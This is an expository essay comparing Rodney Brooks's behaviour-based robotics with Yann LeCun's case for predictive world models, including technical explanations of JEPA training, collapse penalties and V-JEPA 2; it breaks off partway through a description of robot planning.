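The robot Herbert looked for empty soda cans in the offices at MIT and took them back to where it had started. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another, and it kept no information for longer than three seconds. When a laser scanner picked up something shaped like a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm faced the object. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started to search for the can when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Herbert followed one set of rules for turning at doors when its hand was empty and another to get home when it held a can.

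Herbert neither planned paths nor built maps, though people watching it easily assumed that it did both, which shows the risk of judging a machine's inner workings by its behaviour. The evidence that Herbert could complete the whole errand is thin. Brooks reports tens of trials in finding cans, more than a hundred successful pickups and many hours of navigation, but only "one finale" in which Herbert did everything together. He blames the hardware, because the robot's chips worked loose about every 15 minutes.

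Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground with no central record of where its body, or even any one leg, was. Successive layers of its control network let it stand, walk without sensing anything, adjust to uneven ground by measuring the forces on its legs, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people by their body heat. The team added each ability without altering the network that already worked. An early six-legged robot also learned to coordinate its legs. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, it settled into a gait that moved three legs at a time.

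### The world as its own best model

Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model". The world is always current and complete, while an internal model can go out of date or leave out something important. So a robot that senses the right things often enough can look again instead of remembering or predicting. For example, the controllers for the robot Herbert's arm didn't need a message that the robot had stopped, because they could check whether its wheels were turning.

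Brooks expected this approach to lead all the way to human intelligence, mainly for an evolutionary reason. In his chronology, single-celled life began about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish appeared 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

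This inference is weaker than it looks. In the same chronology, a billion years pass between the first cells and photosynthetic plants, yet a robot does not need to photosynthesise in order to reason. Brooks considers the possibility that symbols were the key invention and that engineers can start with them, but he answers that robots based on symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a reasonable point about robots moving around rooms in 1990, but it is little evidence about mathematics or language. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) argues that once people had language, they could store what they learned and teach it to others, and that culture transmits information much faster than genes do. If he is right, the higher skills could have developed quickly without being simple.

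### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh took Brooks to claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and wrote his paper to ask whether that is true. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise a property that several things share, apply it to other things and reason about cases that aren't present. Someone with the concept of red can think about an apple being red while looking at a green one.

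He accepts that perception can control surprisingly complex activity. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a telling corner, try a piece and see whether it fits. There is no need to think several moves ahead because a correct piece never makes a later one impossible. But this works only when cues in the immediate surroundings are enough to pick out a good action, and Kirsh lists five kinds of activity for which they often aren't:

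- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a future danger
- using information that doesn't depend on one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity, including much of language

Even making tea for guests involves several of these. Simple control systems may manage to pour and stir, but somebody has to work out how many cups to bring and how to stack a tray so that nothing falls on the way to the next room. Kirsh also doubts that skills built Brooks's way will generalise. If a robot's hand finds a Coke can by detecting a red streak and a shiny curved surface, the same control system will be of little use for a coffee cup. A representation of shape would show how the two objects are alike.

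Brooks denies that he banned all representation. He objected to traditional symbolic schemes and explicit representations of goals, but had always allowed partial models suited to a particular task. He cites Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed to build a map as it explored. Each landmark gets its own small group of finite state machines, with links to neighbouring landmarks. When someone presses a button to choose a destination, a signal spreads out from that landmark through the links. When the signal reaches the robot's present location, it indicates which way to go. Toto can therefore plan a route and predict which landmark should come next, without a central map for another program to read.

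This is a good answer to anyone who thought a subsumption robot could respond only to what its sensors were detecting at that moment. It is a less convincing answer to Kirsh. Toto can head for a place it can't currently sense, but its map is useful only for getting around. The robot can't apply what it knows about one kind of thing to another, or use advice. The papers also leave large gaps in the programme. In 1990 Brooks said that getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate was an unsolved problem, and in 1991 he reported that his group had tried and failed to make a robot develop new behaviours of its own. He still denied overstating his case to win people over. He believed the approach could explain human intelligence without a traditional reasoning system.

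Another critic questioned the need for robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts the goal of studying complete agents in real environments but points out that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments there are cheaper and easier to repeat. Most of today's LLM-based agents work in this kind of environment.

### Cog

In the early 1990s Brooks's group moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid called Cog. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1994) planned for Cog to learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences to do increasingly abstract tasks. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher on the team, wrote in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* that he expected Cog's talents to include speech.

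Cog had a head, arms and torso with 21 independent joint movements, and it could see, hear and sense balance, touch and joint position. *The cog project* (1999) reports various working routines that linked vision to movement. In one, described by MIT News, the team had taught Cog to flick its eyes towards an object to centre it in view. When they gave the robot a new head with quite different mechanics, the same software learned the skill again. This is good evidence that a robot can adjust its own control system through experience, so engineers don't have to calibrate it by hand.

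Cog never progressed from such skills to abstract thought. Brooks had predicted that thought and consciousness would emerge by themselves as robots dealt with a more complex world, but Cog showed no sign that either was about to emerge. This doesn't refute the idea that thought could develop from bodily experience, since Cog had far less computing power than Moravec's estimate for a brain and far less experience than a child.

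### The disagreement with LeCun

LeCun's approach centers on internal models of the world, which Brooks tried to do without. Planning with LeCun's kind of model is close to the sense-model-plan-act sequence that Brooks rejected, except that a neural network learns the model from data and leaves out unpredictable detail. Brooks objected that a complete model of the environment is impossible to obtain, but this objection doesn't apply to LeCun's kind of model, which isn't meant to be complete.

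Brooks had also objected that robots don't need such models, and that disagreement remains. Kirsh's examples support LeCun, because nobody can observe in advance whether a tray of cups will topple during a walk. The success of Genghis supports Brooks for fast, routine control, where a robot can measure the relevant forces directly. Brooks was also wrong about which learning methods would prove useful. In 1991 he considered backpropagation too slow and awkward for robots, but both LLMs and LeCun's models rely on this method for adjusting neural networks.

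### Why video may not be enough to train hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks criticised the companies building humanoid robots. They promise machines that can take over any manual job, which requires hands about as good as a person's. Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots largely on video of people doing tasks. At Tesla, workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick up objects. Brooks thinks this will fail because video leaves out touch.

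Brooks starts from three great successes of learning from large amounts of data: speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech programs typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineers' research into what a listener needs to hear. Image networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design copied from part of the visual system of cats and monkeys. LLMs start from tokens, which come from writing. People had already developed ways to record sounds, images and words for others to hear, see or read later. Nobody has done this for touch, so we have no large store of touch recordings and don't really know what to record.

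This argument is stronger on the lack of data than on preparing data, because image systems called vision transformers have since done very well with much less built-in structure.

LLMs are a difficult case for Brooks. In 1991 he discussed a project to type in an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge by hand, whose leaders hoped the system would later learn by reading. He predicted that it would keep running into the same problem until it had some form of body. In 2025 he granted that LLMs handle language and general questions better than anyone expected, without the grounding in experience that researchers had thought necessary, though he added that they still make things up. He now defends the claim that skilled hands need touch, which is narrower than the physical grounding hypothesis. This supports the bottleneck claim more than the necessity claim.

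Brooks's evidence about touch comes from people. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table and takes about four times as long.

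The video shows how much people normally depend on touch, but the woman in it did light the match, and she had no time to learn another way of doing it. One reader of the essay made a similar objection, that a program might learn the same task from quite different signals. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary colour cameras, not against using other sensors. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and gave the example of reaching into a bag without seeing inside and pulling out the right object. The bag is a more convincing example than the match, because a camera outside it can't supply the missing information.

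Brooks also doubts that the companies are teaching robots the right thing. They usually train a policy, which maps what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. He suspects that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He finds some university work more promising. In Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the person feels some of the forces through the joints.

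In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots and Brooks thought they were wasting their money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A robot that matched human dexterity using only ordinary cameras would prove him wrong, but one that did so with touch sensors in its fingers would not.

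## Yann LeCun's case that intelligence needs a predictive world model

Brooks wanted robots to look at the world instead of predicting it, but LeCun thinks prediction is what lets people and animals act sensibly in new situations. He has four main arguments that language models lack what this requires, based on how much data the senses deliver, how errors build up in long texts, how unpredictable the details of video are, and how quickly people learn. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

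### A child's data and a language model's

In his lecture slides, LeCun compares an LLM with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he takes each fibre to carry about one byte a second. So the child's eyes have delivered

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}$$

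bytes. A typical LLM trains on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which comes to $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. The child is ahead by a little over a quarter.

The figure for the optic nerve looks reasonable. Moravec estimated that each retina sends signals about a million patches ten times a second. At one bit per signal, two eyes send 2.5 million bytes a second.

This comparison counts bytes, which don't measure information. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 billion bytes and learns almost nothing after the first second. The retina removes some repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, but not the repetition of seeing the same kitchen every morning. Text is repetitive too, though probably less so, because writers tend to leave out what readers already know. If 99 per cent of the visual data and 80 per cent of the text were redundant (invented figures),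 the text would hold about 16 times as much information as the child's visual experience. Nobody knows the right percentages, so the near match between the two byte totals means very little.

LeCun's supporters can partly answer the objection that sensory data is redundant, because self-supervised learning relies on redundancy. A system trains by predicting one part of its input from another, so it needs data whose parts depend on each other. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes this as capturing the mutual dependencies between inputs. Purely random bytes contain as much information as possible, in the technical sense, but a system can't learn anything from them. A child may learn that objects continue to exist by seeing the same cup disappear behind the same jug many times. This is a good reason to take redundant data seriously and also to avoid measuring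 learning in bytes.

LeCun's own work suggests that the quantity of data is not the main problem. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as the four-year-old has been awake, yet it is far less generally competent than a four-year-old. By his count, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. If machines still lack something that children have, it is more likely a better way of learning or a different kind of data. Children also choose what to look at. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that infants prefer to look at faces and at scenes that are neither too simple nor too complicated.

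Children born blind are another difficulty for LeCun's calculation, because they receive none of the bytes he counts and can still grow up with ordinary intelligence. They can hear, touch and move, though, so their case doesn't refute the wider claim about sensory learning.

LeCun's better argument is that text lacks certain information, however much of it there is. He argues in his 2022 paper that much of common sense appears in no text, because people get it from dealing with the physical world. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, add that written sources are unlikely to describe every experiment that people and animals can carry out. Researchers can test this argument by looking for questions about the physical world that text-trained models consistently fail.

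### Errors that multiply

LeCun has argued in lectures that an LLM's long answers are unreliable, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the answer outside the range of correct ones, that these errors are independent, and that nothing later can undo them. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is then

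$$P_n = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

If the error rate is 0.1 per cent per token, a sequence of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct 37 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 0.7 per cent for 5,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion fails if a model can notice its mistakes and repair them. Let $r$ be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on course. If $p_n$ is the chance of being on course after $n$ tokens, then

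$$p_{n+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n).$$

When $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula and $p_n$ falls towards zero. When $r$ is above zero, $p_n$ settles at $r/(r+\varepsilon)$. If the model takes 100 tokens on average to correct a mistake, $r$ is 0.01 and the model is on course 91 per cent of the time, whether after a thousand tokens or a million.

A reliable way of checking answers helps even if the model never corrects itself partway through. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, which the checker can pick out. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines long, shows how much checking matters. An author who never fixed a mistake would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even odds of writing the whole proof correctly. But the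 proof is written in Lean, which rejects faulty steps, so the author can try again.

LeCun's argument still applies to work where $r$ is close to zero. A robot that drops a glass, for example, can't undo the mistake. Errors may also be correlated. A model with a false belief about a drug may repeat it in all ten attempts and approve it each time it checks its work. LLMs should therefore be least reliable at long tasks where mistakes are hard to see or impossible to reverse. This is a narrower claim than saying they can't produce long correct answers.

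Errors also build up in LeCun's own systems. To predict several steps ahead, his world models use each prediction as input for the next, as an LLM does with tokens. His remedy is to carry out only the first step of a plan, observe the result and plan again, using the new observation to correct errors.

### Detail that nobody can predict

LeCun's argument about video is technically stronger, and it explains the design of his world models. An LLM can express its uncertainty about the next token by giving a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. This doesn't work for pictures because there are too many possibilities. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ forms, a number with about 24,000 digits.

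A network could instead predict a single picture, but Dawid and LeCun explain that it will then learn to predict the average of all the possible ones. Suppose a car reaches a fork and is equally likely to go left or right. A certain pixel on the left-hand road will have brightness 1 if the car goes that way and 0 if it doesn't. If the network predicts brightness $b$ and training penalises the square of the error, the expected penalty is

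$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2,$$

which is smallest when $b = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The network therefore predicts a half-transparent car on both roads, although this is something that can't happen.

Modern video generators avoid the blur by also taking a random input, so that each run produces one sharp version of the future. LeCun still objects that they waste capacity. His 2022 paper cites carpet texture, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. Predicting these accurately for long would take enormous resources, and the result would hardly ever change what anyone does. Suppose, for illustration, that leaves cover 300,000 pixels of a frame and a ball rolling into the road covers 400. If training weights every pixel equally, the leaves count 750 times as much as the ball. In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network instead predicts a representation of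 the next frame, which can leave out the leaves. However, it is hard to stop such a network from learning to discard everything else too.

But unpredictable details can still matter. A driver can't be sure whether the car in front will brake, and needs to consider both possibilities. LeCun handles this with a latent variable, an extra input that stands for whatever the system can't work out from what it has seen. At a fork in the road, the variable might be 0 for left and 1 for right, and the world model makes a separate prediction for each.

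In LeCun's 2022 paper, which details the model keeps depends on the design of the network and on a trade-off in training between keeping information and making it predictable. LeCun suggests adding training targets for information that engineers already know to be useful. This is reasonable for a driving system, but harder for one meant to handle any task, because the same detail can matter in one task and be irrelevant in another. Ripples on a pond are useful to someone sailing on it but not to someone walking past. Training a model to predict pixels at least encourages it to represent the ripples. The argument for discarding details therefore seems to be about efficiency, and it becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper.

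The idea that a good learner should ignore most of the detail that reaches its eyes also conflicts with LeCun's comparison between the child and the LLM. If the idea is right, $10^{14}$ bytes is a large overestimate of the child's useful data.

### Twenty hours of driving practice

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Self-driving systems have had vast amounts of data from human drivers and millions of simulated trials, yet in his 2022 paper he judged them still far less reliable. He attributes this to the world model the teenager already has. She knows what will happen if she takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't have to try it, while a system that learns by reinforcement alone may need thousands of trials to find out.

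The paper cites no study for the 20 hours, which is a rule of thumb and covers only the last stage of learning. A 17-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has about 87,000 hours of experience, so the driving practice adds about 0.02 per cent. LeCun would agree, since he argues that the earlier years provide the world model. But this means the proper comparison is with a machine that has also had extensive general training before it starts to practise. Such a machine might need far less practice, whether its earlier training came from text, video or other robots.

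Some of the teenager's advantage may also be inherited. Dupoux and colleagues note that no animal starts life with a randomly initialised neural network, which is how engineers usually start training an artificial one.

Slow learning is also less of a handicap for a machine than for a person, because a company can copy one trained driving system into all its cars, while every teenager has to learn separately. Driverless taxis already operated in parts of San Francisco, Phoenix and Beijing in 2023, when Dawid and LeCun observed that self-driving cars worked well only under restricted conditions, such as fully mapped areas, good weather and wide roads. So machines can learn to drive without learning quickly, but then they depend on having seen similar conditions before. This dependence matters most for jobs that are different every time, such as repairing old houses, because nobody can collect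 thousands of examples of each problem in advance.

### The 2022 architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a design for a machine that would learn and plan in the way LeCun thinks animals do. It is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. LeCun writes that other people had already put forward almost all of its ideas, and that his aim is to fit them together. The design has six modules. Suppose a household robot has to clear the dinner table:

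- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task. It might set the perception module to look for dishes and the cost module to penalise anything left on the table.
- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. It should represent where the glasses are and whether they are full, and ignore the pattern on the tablecloth.
- The world model fills in what the robot can't see, such as the inside of a closed dishwasher, and predicts what would follow from each possible action. It can make several predictions when the outcome is uncertain.
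- The cost module gives each real or predicted state a number for how bad it is, which LeCun calls its energy. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers and covers things like strain on the arm or a low battery. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
- The short-term memory keeps a record of states and their costs. When the robot carries a bottle to the kitchen, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms need to change. The critic learns from these records by comparing earlier states with the costs that came later.
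- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.

LeCun's design has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. A robot that learns about glass while washing up can therefore use that knowledge when it lays the table, but it can plan only one task at a time. LeCun suggests that people may also have a single world model, which would explain why they can consciously work through only one problem at a time.

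LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed as the robot learns, so that the robot can't drift into bad behaviour by changing what it tries to avoid. The designers still have to choose the right costs, and a robot that doesn't foresee an injury won't avoid it, however high a cost they assign to injuries.

### Acting by habit and by planning

The robot can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-1, a learned policy goes straight from the estimated state to an action, without using the world model. This resembles Brooks's robots, except that Brooks's engineers wired most of the responses by hand. In Mode-2, the robot plans:

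1. The perception module estimates the present state, $s_0$.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_T$.
3. The world model predicts each state from the one before: $s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the total, and the robot repeats the prediction until it finds a good plan.
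6. The robot takes the first action, observes the result and starts again.

Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the robot learns the world model and part of the cost from data. He also wants the modules to be differentiable, so that the software can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. It can then use this to improve the whole plan, instead of trying random variations. This suits continuous choices, such as the path of an arm, but LeCun accepts that the robot may need other kinds of search to choose between separate options, such as two cupboards.

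Suppose the robot has to carry six glasses from the table to the kitchen, and that each trip has a cost of 1 and an accident has a cost of 50 (invented figures). The world model predicts a 20 per cent chance of an accident if the robot carries all six at once, 1 per cent per trip if it carries three, and almost none if it carries one. The expected cost is $1 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$ for one trip, $2 + 2 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 3$ for two trips and about 6 for six trips, so the robot makes two trips. If the predictions are accurate, it has chosen well without having to learn by breaking glasses.

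Planning like this is slow and occupies the robot's only world model. In the paper's design, the robot therefore trains its Mode-1 policy to imitate the plans it makes in Mode-2. After enough practice, it can clear the table without planning and use Mode-2 only for unexpected situations.

### Planning at several time scales

The robot can't plan the whole job as a list of finger movements. Detailed predictions become unreliable after a few seconds, and the number of possible plans grows too fast. With only three options at each of 30 steps, there are $3^{30}$ plans, or about 200 trillion.

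LeCun's solution is a hierarchy of world models. The highest level predicts minutes ahead but only in broad terms, such as whether the plates are in the kitchen. Its "actions" are conditions for the level below to satisfy. To get the plates to the kitchen, the next level might require first that the robot is holding them and then that it is standing by the sink. The lowest level chooses movements of the hands and wheels once the robot can see what is in the way. If the 30 steps divide into six subgoals of five steps each, the robot considers $3^6$ combinations of subgoals and then $3^5$ plans for each of the six it chooses, for a total of 2,187 possibilities.

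The saving depends on choosing good subgoals, and LeCun leaves open how the robot would learn to do that. He calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the design. This is a large gap, since breaking an unfamiliar task into manageable steps is much of what people mean by intelligence. It is also awkward for his criticism of LLMs, which can at least write a sensible list of steps for clearing a table.

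### Learning by watching and by doing

The 2022 paper also leaves open how much a machine can learn without acting, which matters for whether intelligence needs a body. LeCun thinks a machine can learn a great deal by observing. According to Dawid and LeCun, babies grasp between the second and sixth months that hidden objects still exist, and begin to understand gravity and inertia around the tenth, when they have had little chance to experiment. But he lists other ways of gathering data, including moving one's eyes, watching somebody else act, moving around and changing things oneself. He says the main open question is how much each contributes.

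In a March 2026 paper, Dupoux and colleagues try to combine these kinds of learning. They argue that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. Engineers choose the data, decide the order of training and start again when conditions change, whereas animals do all this for themselves.

Learning by observation, which the paper calls System A, includes most self-supervised learning. Six-month-old infants can tell individual monkeys apart by their faces, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces through observation alone. This kind of learning works well with large amounts of data, but it offers no way to choose what data to collect and makes it hard to distinguish causes from coincidences.

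System B is learning by action. Infants learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over until something works, not by copying adults. Trial and error can produce entirely new solutions and reveals what causes what, but it takes a great many attempts, especially for a body with 200 or 300 independent movements.

Observation and action can make up for each other's weaknesses. Observation gives the learner a compact description of the world and a model for predicting the results of actions, so it needs fewer trials. Action lets the learner collect the data it needs. A robot that encounters a dishwasher with an unfamiliar catch can watch someone open the door and predict that it can open the door by pulling the handle too. If that fails, it can experiment and use the results to correct its world model.

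The paper proposes a controller called System M to control when to switch. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty and battery level, and uses them to connect and disconnect the other parts, which process the images and movements. It might send camera images to System A for learning, let System B experiment, or replay old memories while the robot is idle, much as animals seem to do in sleep. The configurator in the 2022 design prepares the robot for a task, whereas System M also controls when the robot learns and what it learns from.

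The paper proposes producing System M through simulated evolution rather than having it learn during the robot's life. A set of "genes" specifies System M and the starting state of Systems A and B. The robot lives and learns in a simulator, and a score at the end of its life determines how the genes change. Each life provides only one data point, so the process would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences. If each life contained as much visual data as LeCun attributes to a four-year-old, a million lives would come to about $10^{20}$ bytes.

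The paper presents a design but no working system, and its authors think that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. They also acknowledge that LLMs are acquiring some of the missing abilities, for example by learning when to answer immediately and when to search longer. The design gives action a larger role than LeCun usually does. In his April slides, he advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan goes wrong, but reinforcement learning is one of System B's main methods.

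### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years there, to pursue this programme at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company based in Paris. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

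On its website, AMI Labs lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its intended uses, and promises open publications and open-source software. Much of the research that LeCun presents as its team's work, including V-JEPA 2, is older than the company. In late May, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), researchers in his circle released papers that supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. In September, the company had no product plans to announce, and Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

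## How joint-embedding predictive architectures work and what they have achieved

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is LeCun's proposal for training the world model in his 2022 design. Researchers have since used JEPAs to plan the movements of real robot arms, though so far only for short tasks such as moving a cup across a table.

### The encoder, the predictor and the loss

A JEPA consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image or a stretch of video into a representation, which is a list of numbers. The predictor takes the representation of what the system has seen and estimates the representation of something it hasn't, such as a hidden part of the picture or the next frame. If $x$ is the visible input and $y$ the missing one, training adjusts the networks to reduce the loss

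$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(E(x), c) - E(y) \rVert,$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and the bars stand for some measure of distance between two lists of numbers. The extra input $c$ specifies what to predict. It can be the position of a hidden patch, or an action that a robot took between two frames. With an action as $c$, the trained networks form a world model in the strict sense.

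The encoder produces the target as well as the input, which is the main difference from a video generator. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing the encoder so that it leaves out unpredictable details, such as the fluttering of leaves.

### Why training can collapse

The same freedom can ruin the training. If the encoder gives every input the same list of numbers and the predictor always outputs that list, the loss is zero and the representation is useless. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse in *LeJEPA*. A network that has to redraw the original picture can't reach zero loss this way, because it can't redraw different pictures from the same list. Balestriero and LeCun also describe dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary in only a few directions, so a list of 100 numbers might carry no more information than five would.

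V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse with a second, slower copy of the encoder, which produces the targets. After each training step, the program moves the copy's settings $\bar\theta$ slightly towards the main encoder's settings $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

If $m$ is, say, 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the encoder at each step. Training never adjusts the copy directly, so the encoder can't immediately reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. This usually prevents the encoder from giving every input the same representation, although doing so would still produce a loss of zero. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) add in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity, which makes it hard to analyse.

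Other JEPAs penalise collapse explicitly. Across a batch of images, a variance term penalises any number in the representation that hardly changes, and a covariance term penalises numbers that rise and fall together. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared these terms with the slow copy in small simulated environments. Agents planned their way through 54 per cent of unfamiliar mazes when training used variance and covariance terms, and 4 per cent when it used the slow copy. The networks had fewer than 4 million adjustable settings (parameters) and learned from only 1,000 recorded trajectories, so this is weak evidence about a system the size of V-JEPA 2, for which the slow copy worked. Explicit penalties also add terms that engineers have to balance against each other, and PLDM, an earlier world model of this kind, has seven terms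 in its loss.

### LeJEPA's round cloud

LeJEPA reduces the penalties to one. Each image's representation is a point in space, and the penalty pushes these points towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. This is a round cloud, densest in the middle, that follows the same bell curve along every line through its centre. The penalty therefore discourages both complete collapse, which would shrink the cloud to a point, and dimensional collapse, which would flatten it.

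Balestriero and LeCun also chose this shape because it is the safest when the task isn't known in advance. Researchers often use a representation by fitting a linear formula to it, for example to predict what kind of object is in a picture. If the cloud is longer in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which the formula will do worse than it would with a round cloud.

The penalty is called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg), and it works as follows:

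1. The program picks many random directions in representation space. LeWorldModel, the system that Maes and colleagues built, uses 1,024.
2. It projects the batch of representations onto each direction, so that every image becomes a single number.
3. It measures how far the distribution of those numbers is from a bell curve.
4. It averages this over all the directions, multiplies by a weight and adds the result to the prediction loss.

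The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that a cloud with the right distribution along every direction has the right overall shape. Engineers have little to tune besides the weight. A linear formula on top of a frozen encoder trained with LeJEPA correctly classified 79 per cent of pictures on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

In practice, however, the program processes only a limited batch of images at a time. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, confined them to fewer dimensions, and then adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. Every batch that used only 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90 per cent of those that used only 32.

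They explain this with a short calculation. A flattened cloud is wider in some directions than in others. If it fills $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly, its variance along a random direction itself varies by

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

while chance alone produces a variation of about $2/n$ in a batch of $n$ images. With $d = 64$ and $r = 48$, flattening contributes 0.010 and chance contributes 0.008 in a batch of 256, so the two are hard to tell apart. In a batch of 1,024, chance contributes only 0.002, and the test does reject the flattened cloud. Checking more directions doesn't help.

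Das and Chaudhari also dispute the target, arguing that the safest shape for an unknown task needn't be the best one for real tasks, which have structure. They show that training naturally gives ambiguous images shorter representations than clear ones. Their penalty, PolarReg, controls length and direction separately and allows this pattern. On ImageNet it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher. LeJEPA still looks like a real simplification, but its guarantee against partial collapse holds only with enough images in each batch.

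### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested LeCun's idea that a machine can learn mostly by watching in *V-JEPA 2*. They collected more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They cut each clip into small blocks, hid many of them, and trained an encoder (with up to a billion parameters) and a predictor together to predict the representations of the hidden blocks. The training used no labels or records of anyone's actions.

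To see what V-JEPA 2's encoder had learned, the researchers froze it and trained small networks on its output. It was strongest at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising what people's hands are doing with objects, it scored 75.3 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for the best encoder from outside the V-JEPA family, tested the same way. A version that took in higher-resolution video reached 77.3 per cent. On ImageNet, which requires only a single picture, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6 per cent, compared with 88.0 for an encoder trained on pictures with captions. The higher-resolution version was also tested on predicting what a cook would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 for the previous best system, but its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

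At this stage V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing video but could not predict the effect of a robot's movement. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video from DROID, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Each action is a list of seven numbers describing how the gripper's position, orientation and opening changed between frames a quarter of a second apart. The recordings included failed attempts, and the program had no information about what the operator was trying to do. The researchers also trained the predictor to make two-step predictions from its own output, to make it less sensitive to its own errors.

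V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, which fits LeCun's view well. One could measure how much the video contributed by training the same predictor on top of an encoder that had not been trained on video.

### How the robot chooses a movement

V-JEPA 2-AC controls an arm by the planning method that LeCun calls Mode-2:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a goal representation $z_g$.
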